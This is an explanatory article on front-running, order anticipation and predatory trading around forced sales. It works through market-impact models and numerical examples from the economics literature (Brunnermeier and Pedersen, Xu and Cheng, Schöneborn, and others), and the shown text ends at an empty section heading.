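# Front-running and preemptive market intervention by automated agents: when trading ahead steadies prices and when it deepens crashes

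## What is front-running, and how does it differ from other ways of trading ahead?

Front-running is trading ahead of another party's order using knowledge of that order. In the strict legal sense, the knowledge is confidential or the trader owes a duty to the person placing the order. The standard case is a stockbroker who buys shares for the firm's own account just before carrying out a client's large purchase of the same shares. Economists often use the word more loosely, for any trading ahead of a predicted order. Anticipatory trading is a broader term for all trading ahead of an expected order or price move, whether or not it is lawful and whatever the source of the expectation.

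People traded ahead of large orders on exchange floors long before computers. Programs now do much of it, including automated agents, which decide on and place trades without a person approving each one. People have long disagreed about whether the practice does damage. A trader who buys ahead of a large buyer pushes the price up, and may later push it down by selling the shares.

### How orders move prices

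Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to buy or sell a stated number of shares at a stated price. Suppose the cheapest offers to sell a share are 300 at $100.01, 400 at $100.03 and 600 at $100.06. Someone who wants 1,000 shares immediately takes the 300, the 400 and half of the 600, paying an average of just over $100.03. The purchase uses up the cheaper offers, which raises the lowest available price from $100.01 to $100.06.

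Many of those offers come from market makers, firms that quote a buying price and a slightly higher selling price all day and profit from the difference. A market maker that buys at $99.99 and sells at $100.01 earns two cents a share, but it loses money if the price drops while it holds the shares. Exchanges used to give this job to specialists, who had formal obligations to the market. By the time the US Securities and Exchange Commission published its consultation paper *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), computerised firms trading with their own money had largely replaced the specialists, and these firms generally did not have the same obligations.

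Price impact is the price change an order causes. If a large purchase lifts a share from $100 to $101 and the price then settles at $100.40, the permanent impact is 40 cents and the temporary impact is 60 cents. The usual explanation is that the permanent part reflects information, because other traders suspect the buyer knows something, while the temporary part compensates sellers for trading at short notice. In a resilient market most of the impact is temporary, so prices recover quickly after a large order.

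Impact grows more slowly than the order does. Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025), in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*, describe a regularity that forty years of studies have found in many markets:

price impact ≈ Y × (the day's price range) × √(order size ÷ the day's trading volume)

Here Y is between 0.5 and 1. For a share whose price ranges over 2 per cent in a day, an order for 1 per cent of the day's volume would move the price by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and an order four times as large would move it only twice as much. The impact then fades, fast at first and then very slowly, but how much of it lasts is less certain. Early work estimated that about two-thirds of the peak impact was permanent, but in a later study that tracked prices for several days, the impact kept declining. Maitrier and colleagues reproduced that decline with artificial orders assembled from public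 trade records, and they consider a small permanent impact plausible. Whatever impact remains is hard to measure because ordinary price noise builds up over those days.

Large orders are expensive, so investors split them. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, call the full order the "parent order" and the small trades that carry it out "child orders". Other traders normally see only the child orders, one at a time, and aren't told that they belong together. A firm that can guess the parent order from the child orders has a good idea of which way the price will go next.

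Trading ahead of a sale means selling first. A trader who owns no shares can do this by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. In the example from the SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales*, an investor sells borrowed shares at $60, buys them back at $40, and keeps the $20 difference, less costs. If the price had risen to $80, the investor would have lost $20 a share.

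Leverage means buying with borrowed money, and it can take the timing of a sale out of the owner's hands. The SEC's *Understanding Margin Accounts* describes an investor who buys $16,000 of securities, half of it with a loan from the broker. If the securities fall to $12,000, the investor's stake falls to $4,000. A broker that requires a stake of 40 per cent, or $4,800, may then issue a margin call, a demand for the missing $800. An investor who cannot pay must sell, and most margin agreements let the broker sell without waiting. Selling securities to repay the loan leaves the stake at $4,000, so the holding must shrink to $10,000 before the stake makes up 40 per cent of it. Covering the $800 shortfall this way therefore takes a sale of $2,000, or more if the selling itself lowers the price. A forced sale, meaning one that the holder cannot postpone, goes ahead at whatever price the market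 offers, which gives other traders a reason to predict it.

### A broker who buys first

In a simplified example, a share trades at $50.00, every 1,000 shares bought from the market raise the price by one cent, and every 1,000 sold to the market lower it by one cent. A client asks a broker to buy 100,000 shares. An honest broker buys them, which pushes the price from $50.00 to $51.00, and the client pays $5,050,000, an average of $50.50 a share.

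A dishonest broker goes about it differently:

1. Before touching the client's order, the broker buys 10,000 shares for its own account. The price rises to $50.10, and the broker pays $500,500.
2. The broker starts on the client's order and buys 90,000 shares from the market while the price climbs from $50.10 to $51.00. These cost the client $4,549,500.
3. The broker sells its own 10,000 shares to the client at $51.00, for $510,000.

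The client gets the same 100,000 shares but pays $5,059,500. The extra $9,500 is the broker's profit. The other sellers receive $5,050,000 in total, as they would have with an honest broker, and the price still finishes at $51.00.

Suppose instead that the broker keeps its shares until the client's order is complete. Other traders must now sell 100,000 shares to the client on top of the 10,000 they sold to the broker, and the price peaks at $51.10. The client pays $10,000 more than with an honest broker, and the broker makes that $10,000 by selling as the price falls back to $51.00. The client loses almost the same amount in both cases, but selling late produces an overshoot, a price move beyond the lasting level that later reverses.

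The broker also runs less risk than an ordinary speculator. If bad news arrives after the broker has bought, the broker can still sell to the client. The SEC made this point about trading firms that detect large orders from outside, which may treat such an order as a free option to fall back on if the price moves against them.

### Sorting the ways of trading ahead

This broker differs from other people who trade early in where the knowledge came from, whether the trader owes the other party a duty, and when the trader reverses the position.

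| Practice | Source of the knowledge | Duty to the other party | Typical time of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker front-running | A client's confidential order | Yes | During the client's order or just after it |
| Inference by high-frequency traders | Patterns in market data, or small test orders | Normally none | During or after, depending on how long the firm can hold a position |
| Trading ahead of index and fund rebalancing | Published rules and dates | Normally none | Often while the fund trades |
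| Back-running | The part of an order that has already gone through | Normally none | After the order is complete |
| Stabilising intervention | Any of these | Depends on who runs it | During the order, if the aim is to supply missing buyers or sellers |

US regulators define front-running by the trader's knowledge and duty. FINRA's *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*, the rule for American brokers, bans trading on private knowledge of an imminent large order, with exceptions such as client consent. A firm that runs pattern-recognition software on public data, or sends small "pinging" orders to find out who is waiting, is not using private knowledge or breaching a duty. The SEC calls this order anticipation. Hirschey (2020), in *Do high-frequency traders anticipate buying and selling pressure?*, found evidence that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of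 a second, anticipate orders. Their aggressive purchases and sales came before those of other investors, and the pattern was stronger when the others had trouble disguising their orders.

The buyer in the broker example loses the same amount however the broker learned of the order, so trading on a lawful prediction can cost the buyer just as much. But anticipating orders can also make prices more informative or markets more liquid, most clearly when everyone can predict the orders. Larry Harris therefore overgeneralized when, in a 2003 treatise that the SEC quoted, he called order anticipators "parasitic traders" who do neither.

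An index fund holds the shares on a published list, so when a share joins the list, the fund has to buy it around a date that other traders know. Some commodity funds also replace their expiring futures, contracts for a later purchase or sale, on a predictable schedule. Bessembinder and co-authors, cited by Barone and Lillo, studied one large fund of this sort and found that trading conditions improved around those dates. Barone and Lillo's own evidence comes from Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where a trader can make an order's direction, size and duration public before it starts. They compared 465,000 such orders with 4.3 million large orders that traders split up without announcing. The announced orders moved the price by about 0.1 per cent less while they ran, and there was little or no sign of others trading ahead of them. Traders chose whether to announce, so part of the gap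 may reflect who announces, but traders who used both methods also paid less when they announced. A buyer who announces a slow purchase probably isn't acting on urgent private information, and the notice gives sellers time to come to the market.

The effect on prices depends more on when a trader reverses their position than on how they learned of the order. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) sets out what theory predicts when a fast trader meets a large purchase. A market maker sells to the buyer, and the price falls back afterwards. A predatory trader, who exploits another's need to trade, buys alongside the buyer at first and sells to them towards the end, and the price also falls back. A back-runner needs time to notice the order, then buys alongside and holds until it is complete. The price stays up because the buyer was right about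 what the asset is worth. These labels describe trades better than they describe firms. In Swedish shares between 2011 and 2013, ten high-frequency firms as a group began by selling to institutional buyers, but switched to buying alongside them when an order ran beyond about seven hours.

Xu and Cheng (2023), in *The Effects of High-Frequency Anticipatory Trading*, model what makes a fast trader reverse direction. The trader gets an imperfect signal that a large, well-informed investor is about to trade, and trades first in the same direction. When the investor's order arrives, a trader who can comfortably hold a position keeps trading in that direction, which always costs the investor money. A trader who finds holding a position expensive takes the other side of the order, which may leave the investor better off.

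That possibility seems to conflict with the broker example, where the client loses every dollar the broker gains. Xu and Cheng (2023), in *Are Large Traders Harmed by Front-running HFTs?*, show when it can occur, using a simpler model in which the fast trader always reverses its early trade. However accurate the fast trader's prediction, the investor gains if the variance of random trading in the early period is more than about 15 per cent of its variance in the later one. The random orders hide the early purchase, so it moves the price little, and the fast trader sells the shares back while the investor is buying. In the broker example, the price moves by a fixed one cent per 1,000 shares, so random orders can't reduce the effect of the early purchase.

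Strictly speaking, back-running is trading ahead of only the remainder of an order. In Yang and Zhu's model (*Back-Running*, 2020), back-runners start with no information about the asset. They receive a noisy signal of what informed investors bought in an earlier round, infer part of what those investors know, and trade alongside them in the next round. If the signal is precise enough, the investors protect themselves by adding random amounts to their early orders, which in practice could mean irregular trade sizes or intervals. Yang and Zhu also cite evidence that brokers sometimes leak informed orders to their best clients, who then trade the same way.

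Stabilising intervention fits the table awkwardly because the trader's purpose defines it. The trader wants to reduce a price swing, whether or not the trade makes money, and the order book does not record that aim. A program that sells short before an expected forced sale and buys back during it may place exactly the same orders for an owner who wants a profit as for one who wants a calmer market, and the price will respond in the same way to both.

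### What it means to stabilise a price

"Stabilise" can mean reducing the maximum fall from the highest price to the lowest, lowering volatility (the typical size of price moves over a given interval), or bringing the price closer to fundamental value (what the asset's future income is worth today).

An intervention can achieve some of these at the expense of others. Suppose a forced sale with no news behind it pushes a share worth $100 down to $96 for an hour before the price recovers. Early trading might spread the pressure so that the price stays at $98 for three hours instead. The maximum fall halves and the hourly moves shrink, but the average gap from fundamental value over those three hours rises from $1.33 to $2.

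The conflict is sharper when the bad news is real. If the share's value drops from $100 to $90, a price that goes straight to $90 is accurate but, for a moment, very volatile. If an agent keeps buying so that the price comes down in steps of $2 an hour, the chart is smoother, but the total fall is the same and other buyers overpay for four hours. SEC staff have used a measure that helps to distinguish real news from price moves that soon reverse. It compares the variance of returns over short periods with the variance over longer ones. News affects both, whereas moves that soon reverse mainly affect the short-period variance.

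Prices can also move towards fundamental value sooner without ending up closer to it. Van Kervel and Menkveld note that back-runners speed prices towards value by taking part of the informed investor's profit. In Xu and Cheng's model in which the fast trader chooses whether to reverse, early trading reveals information sooner, which reduces the losses of slower, uninformed traders. But the fast trader adds no information, and the final price is no more accurate than it would otherwise have been.

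Fundamental value is the hardest of the three targets because nobody can observe it while a price is falling, whereas anyone can compute the maximum fall or volatility from prices alone. An agent that tries to keep the price near fundamental value must first judge whether the sellers are forced to sell or know something about the asset's value.

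## When does trading early smooth prices?

In a 1953 essay defending floating exchange rates, Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument that speculators steady prices. He argued that speculators make money by buying when prices are low, which raises them, and selling when prices are high, which lowers them, so prices swing less. Speculators who did the opposite would widen the swings, but they would lose money. *Price Destabilizing Speculation* (Hart and Kreps, 1986) quotes Friedman as writing that calling speculation destabilising "is largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money". *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3*, a post on the blog Market Monetarist, explains that losses soon drive out speculators who keep selling undervalued currencies and buying overvalued ones, so most of those who remain steady prices.

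Someone who trades ahead of a large sale seems to fit Friedman's description. The trader sells while the price is still high and buys back during the sale, when the price is low.

### When profit implies steadier prices

In a simple market, a few lines of algebra prove Friedman right. Let q be the price in some period without speculators, and S the number of shares they sell in that period, with purchases counted as negative. Each share sold lowers that period's price by c, so the actual price is q − cS. The speculators finish with no position, so their sales and purchases add up to zero and the average price stays the same. Summing over all periods:

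speculators' profit = Σ qS − c Σ S²

change in the sum of squared deviations from the average price = −2c Σ qS + c² Σ S²

If the profit is positive, Σ qS must be larger than c Σ S². The second line is then less than −c² Σ S², so the variance of the price falls.

The proof works only if each share moves the price by the same amount in every period and yesterday's trades don't affect today's price. Lien (1984), in *Speculation and Price Stability Under Uncertainty*, reports Farrell's more general result. If past trades don't affect today's price, Friedman's claim holds in a two-period market for any continuous, downward-sloping demand curve. With three or more periods, it holds only if the demand curve is a straight line.

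Lien then lets demand vary at random. A single speculator who knows the current state of demand does best by closing half the gap between the price and its average, which cuts the variance of the price by three-quarters. But speculation can raise the variance when speculators make mistakes. In one of Lien's examples, trading one share moves the price nine times as far in thin periods as in busy ones, and speculators' orders contain random errors of the same typical size in both. The speculators still expect to make money, but the variance rises by about 26 per cent because their errors move the price so much in thin periods.

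### Profitable speculators who unsettle prices

Baumol (1957) gave a counterexample to the claim that profitable speculation must stabilise prices, and complained that most of the mathematics on the subject was static. Stability depends on how prices move over time, so we cannot determine whether speculation is stabilising just by comparing buying and selling prices. Baumol accepted that profitable speculation might often steady prices, and left the question of how often to empirical research.

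According to Hart and Kreps, Baumol's counterexample and others from the 1950s and 1960s rely either on speculators who are few enough to influence the price or on ordinary traders with irrational expectations. A made-up example shows why the ordinary traders' expectations matter. A share would stay at 100 if speculators left it alone, and every share bought or sold moves the price by 0.1. A speculator buys 10 shares, which raises the price to 101. Some traders expect the rise to continue and buy 20 shares, which raises it to 103. The speculator then sells its 10 shares, and the price drops to 102. The disappointed traders sell their 20, and it returns to 100. If each trade fills at the average of the prices before and after it, the speculator makes 20 and the other traders lose 20. The price would not have moved at all without the speculator.

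Hart and Kreps avoid both weaknesses with an example in which speculators compete and everyone has the same information and draws the right conclusions from it. The market is for a storable crop, and 100 new units arrive each period. In 99 periods out of 100, consumers pay $10 a unit for up to 100 units, and the price falls to $9 as the quantity sold rises to 130. In the remaining period, they will pay $1,000 a unit for any quantity. A warning always appears one period before such a spike, but nine out of ten warnings are false. Speculators can store up to 50 units, but they get back only three for every five they put in.

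Storing the crop after a warning earns an expected profit of more than $2,700. Fifty units cost $500 and leave 30 to sell, which fetch $30,000 if the warning was right and at least $270 if it was wrong. The purchase doesn't raise the price, because consumers won't pay more than $10 in an ordinary period. But if the warning is false and no new one appears, speculators sell their 30 units on top of the usual 100, and the price drops to $9. This happens in about 8 per cent of periods. The spikes still reach $1,000, so this profitable speculation widens the range of prices.

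Profitable speculators in this market buy when the chance of a rise is high enough, which contradicts the premise that they buy when the price is low. They usually buy at $10 and sell at $9 or $10. Hart and Kreps admit that they chose the numbers to make the example stark, and that with less extreme demand the stored crop would lower the price spikes. They also think the example resembles real markets, where reports of coming wars or famines are far more common than actual wars or famines.

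Better foresight doesn't always make speculation stabilising. Speculation never pushes the lowest price below where it would otherwise have been if speculators can see the whole future, or if demand in each period is independent of the last and nobody has advance information about it. But if speculators can see only a fixed number of periods ahead, Hart and Kreps can always construct a market in which speculation destabilises the price, even though the speculators' forecasts are perfect.

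Later work relaxed other assumptions. In Stein's 1987 model, new speculators can make the price less informative for existing traders, which can destabilise the price even though everyone is rational. Banerjee, Jagannathan and Wang (2023), in *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, remove uncertainty. A large speculator buys a commodity from two big producers, stores it and sells it later. Without the speculator, the price would be the same in both periods. The speculator uses limit orders, which cap what a buyer will pay, to buy at a lower price than it later sells for. Each producer would gain if it alone accepted the offer, so both accept and end up worse off.

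Whether early trading steadies prices can also depend on how long a shock lasts. In *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, Ljungqvist finds that when shocks to money growth persist, speculators buy strong currencies and sell weak ones, which makes exchange rates more volatile. When the shocks are temporary, speculators buy weak currencies in the hope of a recovery, which steadies exchange rates, as Friedman claimed.

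Less stable prices aren't necessarily worse for people. In Hart and Kreps's crop market, consumers gain from destabilising speculation because they sometimes pay $9 instead of $10, though whoever supplies the crop may lose.

### Selling 100 shares

Traders who foresee an order and smooth the price can leave the person placing the order better or worse off. Suppose a holder must sell 100 shares in a single period. The price starts at 100 and falls by 0.1 for each share sold. Everyone who trades in a period trades at the average of the prices before and after that period's net trade. If no one anticipates the sale, the holder pushes the price from 100 to 90 and receives 95 a share, or 9,500 in total.

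Now suppose anticipators sell 50 shares short one period earlier and buy them back during the holder's sale. If price impact is permanent, their early sale takes the price from 100 to 95, and they receive 97.5 a share. In the next period the holder sells 100 shares while they buy 50, so the net sale of 50 takes the price from 95 to 90, and everyone trades at 92.5. The price falls in two equal steps instead of one large one, but the holder receives 9,250, which is 250 less than without the anticipators. They earn that 250, or 5 a share.

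If price impact is temporary, the price climbs back to 100 before the holder sells. The net sale of 50 shares then lowers it only to 95, and everyone trades at 97.5. The holder receives 9,750. The anticipators earn nothing because they buy at 97.5, the same price at which they sold.

Real markets lie in between. If a fraction r of the early price fall disappears before the holder sells, the holder receives 9,250 + 500r and the anticipators earn 250 × (1 − r).

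| Share of the early fall that fades | Price during the early sale | Price during the holder's sale | Holder receives | Anticipators earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anticipators | stays at 100 | 100 to 90 | 9,500 | – |
| None | 100 to 95 | 95 to 90 | 9,250 | 250 |
| Half | 100 to 95 | 97.5 to 92.5 | 9,500 | 125 |
| Three-quarters | 100 to 95 | 98.75 to 93.75 | 9,625 | 62.5 |
| All | 100 to 95 | 100 to 95 | 9,750 | 0 |

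Anticipators halve the largest fall in any one period, from 10 to 5, whatever the value of r, so a smoother price path does not indicate whether the holder is better off. The holder gains only if the market is resilient enough for more than half of the early impact to fade. Bessembinder and co-authors reached a similar conclusion in a fuller model.

Other buyers account for the difference. When impact is permanent, they pay 9,500 in total with or without anticipators, so every dollar the anticipators make comes from the holder. When impact is temporary, they pay 9,750 with anticipators present, because they absorb only 50 shares at a time and can't demand such a large discount. Anticipators are useful to a holder who can't spread out the sale, while a patient holder could get the same 9,750 by selling 50 shares in each period.

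Each share that anticipators sell early adds 5 to the holder's proceeds if price impact is temporary and takes away 5 if it is permanent, so competition among anticipators helps the holder only in the temporary case and hurts in the permanent one. With temporary impact, a lone anticipator would sell only 25 shares early, earning 62.5 and leaving the holder with 9,625. Rivals would keep adding early sales until the total reached 50 shares and the profit disappeared. The example depends on anticipators buying back during the sale, since the price can overshoot if they wait until afterwards.

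### Announcing the sale in advance

A seller who has no private information can try to get a better price by announcing the sale beforehand. Traders call this sunshine trading. *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1991) gives two reasons why it can work.

Buyers normally worry that a large seller knows the shares are worth less than their price. Suppose a quarter of large anonymous sellers know that a share is worth $2 less than its price. A buyer who can't tell them from the rest will offer 50 cents less to cover the expected loss. A seller who can convince buyers that the sale has nothing to do with the share's value avoids that discount.

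Buyers also want compensation for holding more shares than they would like. Suppose each buyer asks for a price discount of one cent for every 1,000 shares it takes. If five buyers are available for a sale of 100,000 shares, each must take 20,000 and the price falls by 20 cents. If announcing the sale brings in 20 buyers, each takes 5,000 and the price falls by 5 cents. Some people who hear about the sale may sell ahead of it, but buyers with cash ready limit how far that pushes the price down.

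The announcement has to be believable, because a seller with bad news would also want to make it. Committing to a size and time in advance helps show that the seller isn't acting on urgent private information. Admati and Pfleiderer found that sunshine trading usually lowers costs for those who announce, but could help or hurt everyone else. For example, suppose that 25 of every 100 anonymous sellers are informed, and 40 of the uninformed ones start announcing their orders. Informed sellers then make up 25 of the remaining 60, and the discount for the risk of bad news rises from 50 to 83 cents.

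The lower cost of announced orders on Hyperliquid fits this account. Xu and Cheng also cite three studies, by Murphy and Thirumalai, Brøgger, and Yan and colleagues, which found that predictable orders attract people willing to take the other side and move prices less.

### Imperfect predictions and random trading

Most large orders arrive without an announcement, so anyone trading ahead of them has to guess. In Xu and Cheng's models, the large investor knows what the asset is worth and chooses how much to trade. Dealers see only the total of all orders in each period and set the price at the asset's expected value given that total. Their response to an order therefore depends on how much random trading ("noise trading") accompanies it.

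In Xu and Cheng's simpler model, where the fast trader always reverses its early trade, the investor can gain or lose from the fast trader's presence, depending on the amount of early noise trading. Suppose the fast trader predicts the order perfectly. If noise trading has the same variance in the early period as in the later one, the fast trader trades ahead with about 37 per cent of the investor's quantity, and the investor's expected profit is about 37 per cent higher than without a fast trader. If the early variance is only 1 per cent of the later one, the fast trader trades ahead with about 14 per cent, but the investor loses almost 40 per cent of the expected profit, because dealers can then infer a lot about what the investor knows from even a small early trade.

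Dealers break even in the model, so when the investor and the fast trader both gain, the money must come from noise traders. It comes from the early ones, who would otherwise trade before any information reached the price and lose nothing on average.

The investor often earns less when the fast trader's prediction gets worse. A less accurate prediction makes the fast trader more cautious, so it moves the price less before the investor's order arrives, but it also has fewer shares to trade back when the investor needs them. If early noise trading has at least half the variance of later noise trading, the harm from having fewer shares outweighs the benefit of the smaller price move, and any loss of accuracy reduces the investor's profit.

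With less early noise trading, the investor does best when the fast trader's prediction is moderately bad. For example, if the variance of early noise trading is 12 per cent of that of later noise trading, the investor loses when the variance of the prediction error is below about 0.19 times that of later noise trading. Above that level the investor gains. The gain is largest at about 2.4 times, then shrinks towards zero because a fast trader who can predict almost nothing hardly trades.

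The effect on the investor also depends on what the fast trader predicts. If it predicts the total of the investor's order and the accompanying noise trades, the investor always gains, provided there is some noise trading in the early period. Li (2018) modelled fast traders who predict the same total and concluded that they always harm the investor. Xu and Cheng attribute the disagreement to Li's assumptions that there is no early noise trading and that dealers don't adjust how strongly they respond to orders when fast traders are present.

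A fast trader who keeps its position always harms the investor, so Xu and Cheng suggest tighter limits on the positions that fast traders can hold during the day, to push them to reverse their trades. This could backfire, because their own results show that when early noise trading is scarce and predictions are good, a fast trader who reverses can do more harm than one who doesn't.

These results are hard to apply to forced sales. The investor in the models profits from private information and can trade less when conditions are bad. Someone selling to meet a margin call may have no private information about the asset and can't reduce the order.

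## When does trading ahead of a forced sale make the fall worse?

In the example of the 100-share sale, the anticipators sold 50 shares early and bought them back while the holder was selling. If price impact is permanent, they can earn more by waiting to buy back until the holder has finished. Their early sale still takes the price from 100 to 95. The holder then sells 100 shares while nobody is buying back, so the price drops from 95 to 85 and the holder receives 9,000. The anticipators then buy back their 50 shares, which lifts the price to 90. They sold at an average of 97.5 and bought at an average of 87.5, so they earn 500.

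| What the anticipators do | Price path | Holder receives | Anticipators earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100, 90 | 9,500 | – |
| Sell 50, buy back during the sale | 100, 95, 90 | 9,250 | 250 |
| Sell 50, buy back after the sale | 100, 95, 85, 90 | 9,000 | 500 |
| Sell 150, buy back during the sale | 100, 85, 90 | 8,750 | 750 |

The price ends at 90 in every case, but it first falls to 85 if the anticipators buy back late or if they sell more shares early than the holder will sell.

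An overshoot can force out people who would otherwise have kept their shares. Suppose a second holder owns 50 shares, bought with borrowed money, and will get a margin call if the price falls to 87. If the anticipators stay away, or sell 50 shares and buy them back during the sale, the price never goes below 90 and the second holder avoids the margin call. If they wait until the sale ends to buy back, the price reaches 85 and the second holder has to sell too, at an average of 82.5 a share, which pushes the price down to 80. The anticipators then buy back at an average of 82.5 instead of 87.5, so their profit rises from 500 to 750, and the price recovers only to 85.

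### Why rivals sell alongside a distressed trader

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, model a market with a few large traders, such as hedge funds, and many long-term investors, such as pension funds. The long-term investors buy more as the price falls, but they don't try to profit from short-term swings. They hold every share that the large traders don't, which gives a simple equation for the price:

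price = μ − λ × (S − X)

Here μ is the asset's expected final payoff, S is the total number of shares, X is the number the large traders hold, and λ is the price change per share. When the large traders sell, the price stays lower until they buy the shares back or the asset makes its final payoff.

Each large trader has a position limit, which represents limited capital or a cap on risk. The limit is essential because traders with unlimited capital would buy until the price reached μ. The large traders also avoid trading above a certain speed because doing so would cost them extra. At some point one or more of them get into trouble and must sell everything, and the others learn who is in trouble.

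In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, there are 40 shares with an expected payoff of 140, and each share not held by the two large traders lowers the price by 1 (λ = 1). The large traders hold 8 shares each and can each hold up to 10, so the price starts at 140 − (40 − 16) = 116. When one has to sell its 8 shares, the other sells its own 8 at the same time and speed, and the price drops to 100. The second trader then buys 10 shares, which lifts the price to 110. If it had kept its 8 shares and bought 2 more after the forced sale, the price would have fallen only to 108.

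The healthy trader keeps selling below 110, even though it knows the price will return there, because the distressed trader is still pushing the price down. The last share it sells fetches 101 on average, and buying it back costs 100.50.

The distressed trader receives 864 for its shares, compared with 896 if the other trader had waited. The predator gains the difference of 32. Long-term investors as a group neither gain nor lose from the predation.

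Competition among predators reduces the overshoot. Each wants to buy back before the others push the price up, so they all start buying while the distressed traders are still selling. The overshoot equals λ times one trader's position limit, times the number of distressed traders, divided by the total number of large traders minus one. Brunnermeier and Pedersen illustrate this by dividing the same total holdings and capacity among more and more traders, a third of them in distress:

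| Distressed traders | Predators | Lowest price | Final price | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 110.00 | 113.33 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 6 | 112.50 | 113.33 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 18 | 113.08 | 113.33 | 0.26 |

Even when the overshoot vanishes, distressed traders can receive less than a secret sale would bring. This happens if the traders start close enough to their position limits, however many predators compete, because the price falls before the distressed traders have sold most of their shares.

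Rearranging Brunnermeier and Pedersen's condition shows that a predator sells first if the forced sale is larger than the combined spare capacity of the *other* predators. Suppose three traders can each hold at most 10 shares, and one of them is in distress. If each holds 8 shares, the forced sale is 8 and the other predator has room for only 2, so both predators sell. If each holds 4, the forced sale is 4 and the other predator has room for 6, so both start buying immediately to get in ahead of each other, and the price rises. A lone predator always sells because it has no competitor.

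Traders are unlikely to leave that much capacity unused, since it earns nothing until a crisis comes. In the model, if there is a 5 per cent chance that one of ten traders will get into trouble, and the others won't be able to see the size of its position, each trader fills 99.5 per cent of its limit beforehand. That leaves far too little room to absorb a forced sale.

Predators do more damage if they can start before the distressed trader does. With two predators and one distressed trader, as in the first row of the table, a head start lowers the minimum price from 110 to 108. A batch auction, which collects orders and fills them all at one price, reduces the damage. Predators can't sell high and buy low within a single auction, so they don't sell at all. In the example with one predator, an auction would raise the minimum price from 100 to 108. Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that real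 trading halts work in essentially this way.

### How one trader's crisis spreads

Brunnermeier and Pedersen also consider traders who must sell everything once their wealth falls to a minimum level. The more traders the market expects to fail, the further the price will drop, and the more wealth each of the others needs to survive. Suppose a trader needs 10 to survive if the market expects one failure, 13 if it expects two, 16 for three and 19 for four. Traders A, B and C have 12, 15 and 18. Traders D, E and F have much more, but D then loses nearly everything on another investment and has to sell.

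If everyone expects only D to fail, the others need just 10, and they all survive. But if everyone expects four failures, they need 19, so A, B and C have to sell and all four fail as expected. Panic can therefore turn a small crisis into a large one.

If E is ruined as well, only the large crisis is possible. Two failures raise the requirement to 13, which is too much for A. A's failure raises it to 16, which is too much for B, and B's failure raises it to 19, which is too much for C. Rescuing one or two traders at the start could save the rest.

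Position limits are fixed in this model, but in practice they depend on lenders. In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009) study what happens when a falling price makes it harder to borrow. In an example from their slides, *Market & Funding Liquidity*, a trader can borrow $90 to buy a $100 share and must put up the other $10, called the margin. A trader with $1,000 can therefore hold 100 shares.

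If the price drops to $95, the trader loses $500. The remaining $500 supports only 50 shares at a margin of $10, so the trader must sell 50. Those sales lower the price again and cause further losses. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a loss spiral. If the lender also raises the margin to $20, the remaining $500 supports only 25 shares, and the trader must sell 75 instead of 50. The extra selling makes the market more volatile, so lenders raise margins again, which is a margin spiral. The two spirals reinforce each other, and their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

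Lenders raise margins when they can't tell whether a price fell because of bad news or a shortage of buyers, and large price moves tend to be followed by more large moves. In October 1987, the margin on a stock-index futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. But if lenders know a fall is temporary, they may lower margins, because a price below fundamental value has less room to fall further. Lower margins let traders buy with less of their own money, which steadies the price.

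A small loss barely affects a market in which traders have plenty of capital, but it can make buyers disappear suddenly when traders are close to their limits. Losses and higher margins reduce everyone's spare capacity. Combined with the 2005 model, this suggests that as prices fall, rivals who would have bought during a forced sale in the morning may sell ahead of it by the afternoon.

### When rivals help the seller

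Schöneborn and Schied (2007), in *Liquidation in the Face of Adversity*, remove the position limits and find that rivals may still either help or prey. One trader must sell a large holding by a deadline. Competitors know about the sale and have more time, so they can still trade after the deadline. The price has a permanent and a temporary component:

price = starting price + γ × (change in everyone's holdings) + η × (everyone's current rate of buying)

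If most of a forced sale's effect on the price is temporary, the price will recover once the seller stops, so competitors buy during the sale and sell afterwards. If most of the effect is permanent, there is little recovery to profit from, so competitors sell alongside the seller and buy back later.

*Trade execution in illiquid markets* (Schöneborn, 2008) gives an exact solution for one competitor. The solution depends on the ratio of the permanent price fall caused by the whole sale to the temporary fall caused by selling at an even pace until the deadline. By the deadline, the competitor is a net buyer if this ratio is below 3 × ln 2 (about 2.08) and a net seller if it is above.

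In Schöneborn's example of a market with mostly temporary impact, the ratio is one-third. The competitor buys about 21 per cent of the seller's holding by the deadline. For a holding worth 10 at the starting price, this raises the seller's proceeds from 6.5 to about 7.2. In the example with mostly permanent impact, the ratio is 3. The competitor has sold short about 9 per cent of the holding's size by the deadline, and the seller's proceeds drop from 7.5 to about 6.9.

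A competitor that ends up as a net buyer can still hurt the seller, because it may sell first and buy only later in the sale. If the competitor has twice as long to trade as the seller, Schöneborn's formulas imply that the seller benefits from its presence only when the ratio of permanent to temporary price impact is below about 1.5. The early estimate that two-thirds of price impact is permanent gives a ratio of 2, at which a single informed competitor does harm. If only a third is permanent, the ratio is 0.5 and the competitor helps. It is hard to say which case is normal because the permanent share is uncertain.

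A shorter deadline also makes other traders more likely to help the seller, because selling faster increases the temporary price impact but not the permanent one, though the faster sale also costs the seller more.

When the sale's impact on the price is mostly temporary, more competitors are always good for the seller. When the impact is mostly permanent, a few competitors prey on the seller, but as their number grows they switch to buying, and the seller can end up better off than with no competitors. A seller who suspects that a few rivals already know about the sale may therefore do best to announce it publicly.

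Schöneborn uses this difference to explain what happened to two failing hedge funds. When Long-Term Capital Management was in trouble in 1998, competitors allegedly traded ahead of its sales, and no single investor was willing to take over its positions. Some of the price gaps it had bet on were still unusually wide a year later, which suggests that the impact was mostly permanent. Amaranth, which traded natural gas, quickly sold its energy portfolio to J.P. Morgan Chase and Citadel in 2006. A few weeks earlier, natural gas prices had recovered within a day from selling pressure on another fund. The contrast fits the theory, but the funds differed in many other ways, and two cases can't show that the type of price impact was the reason.

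### Agreements not to prey

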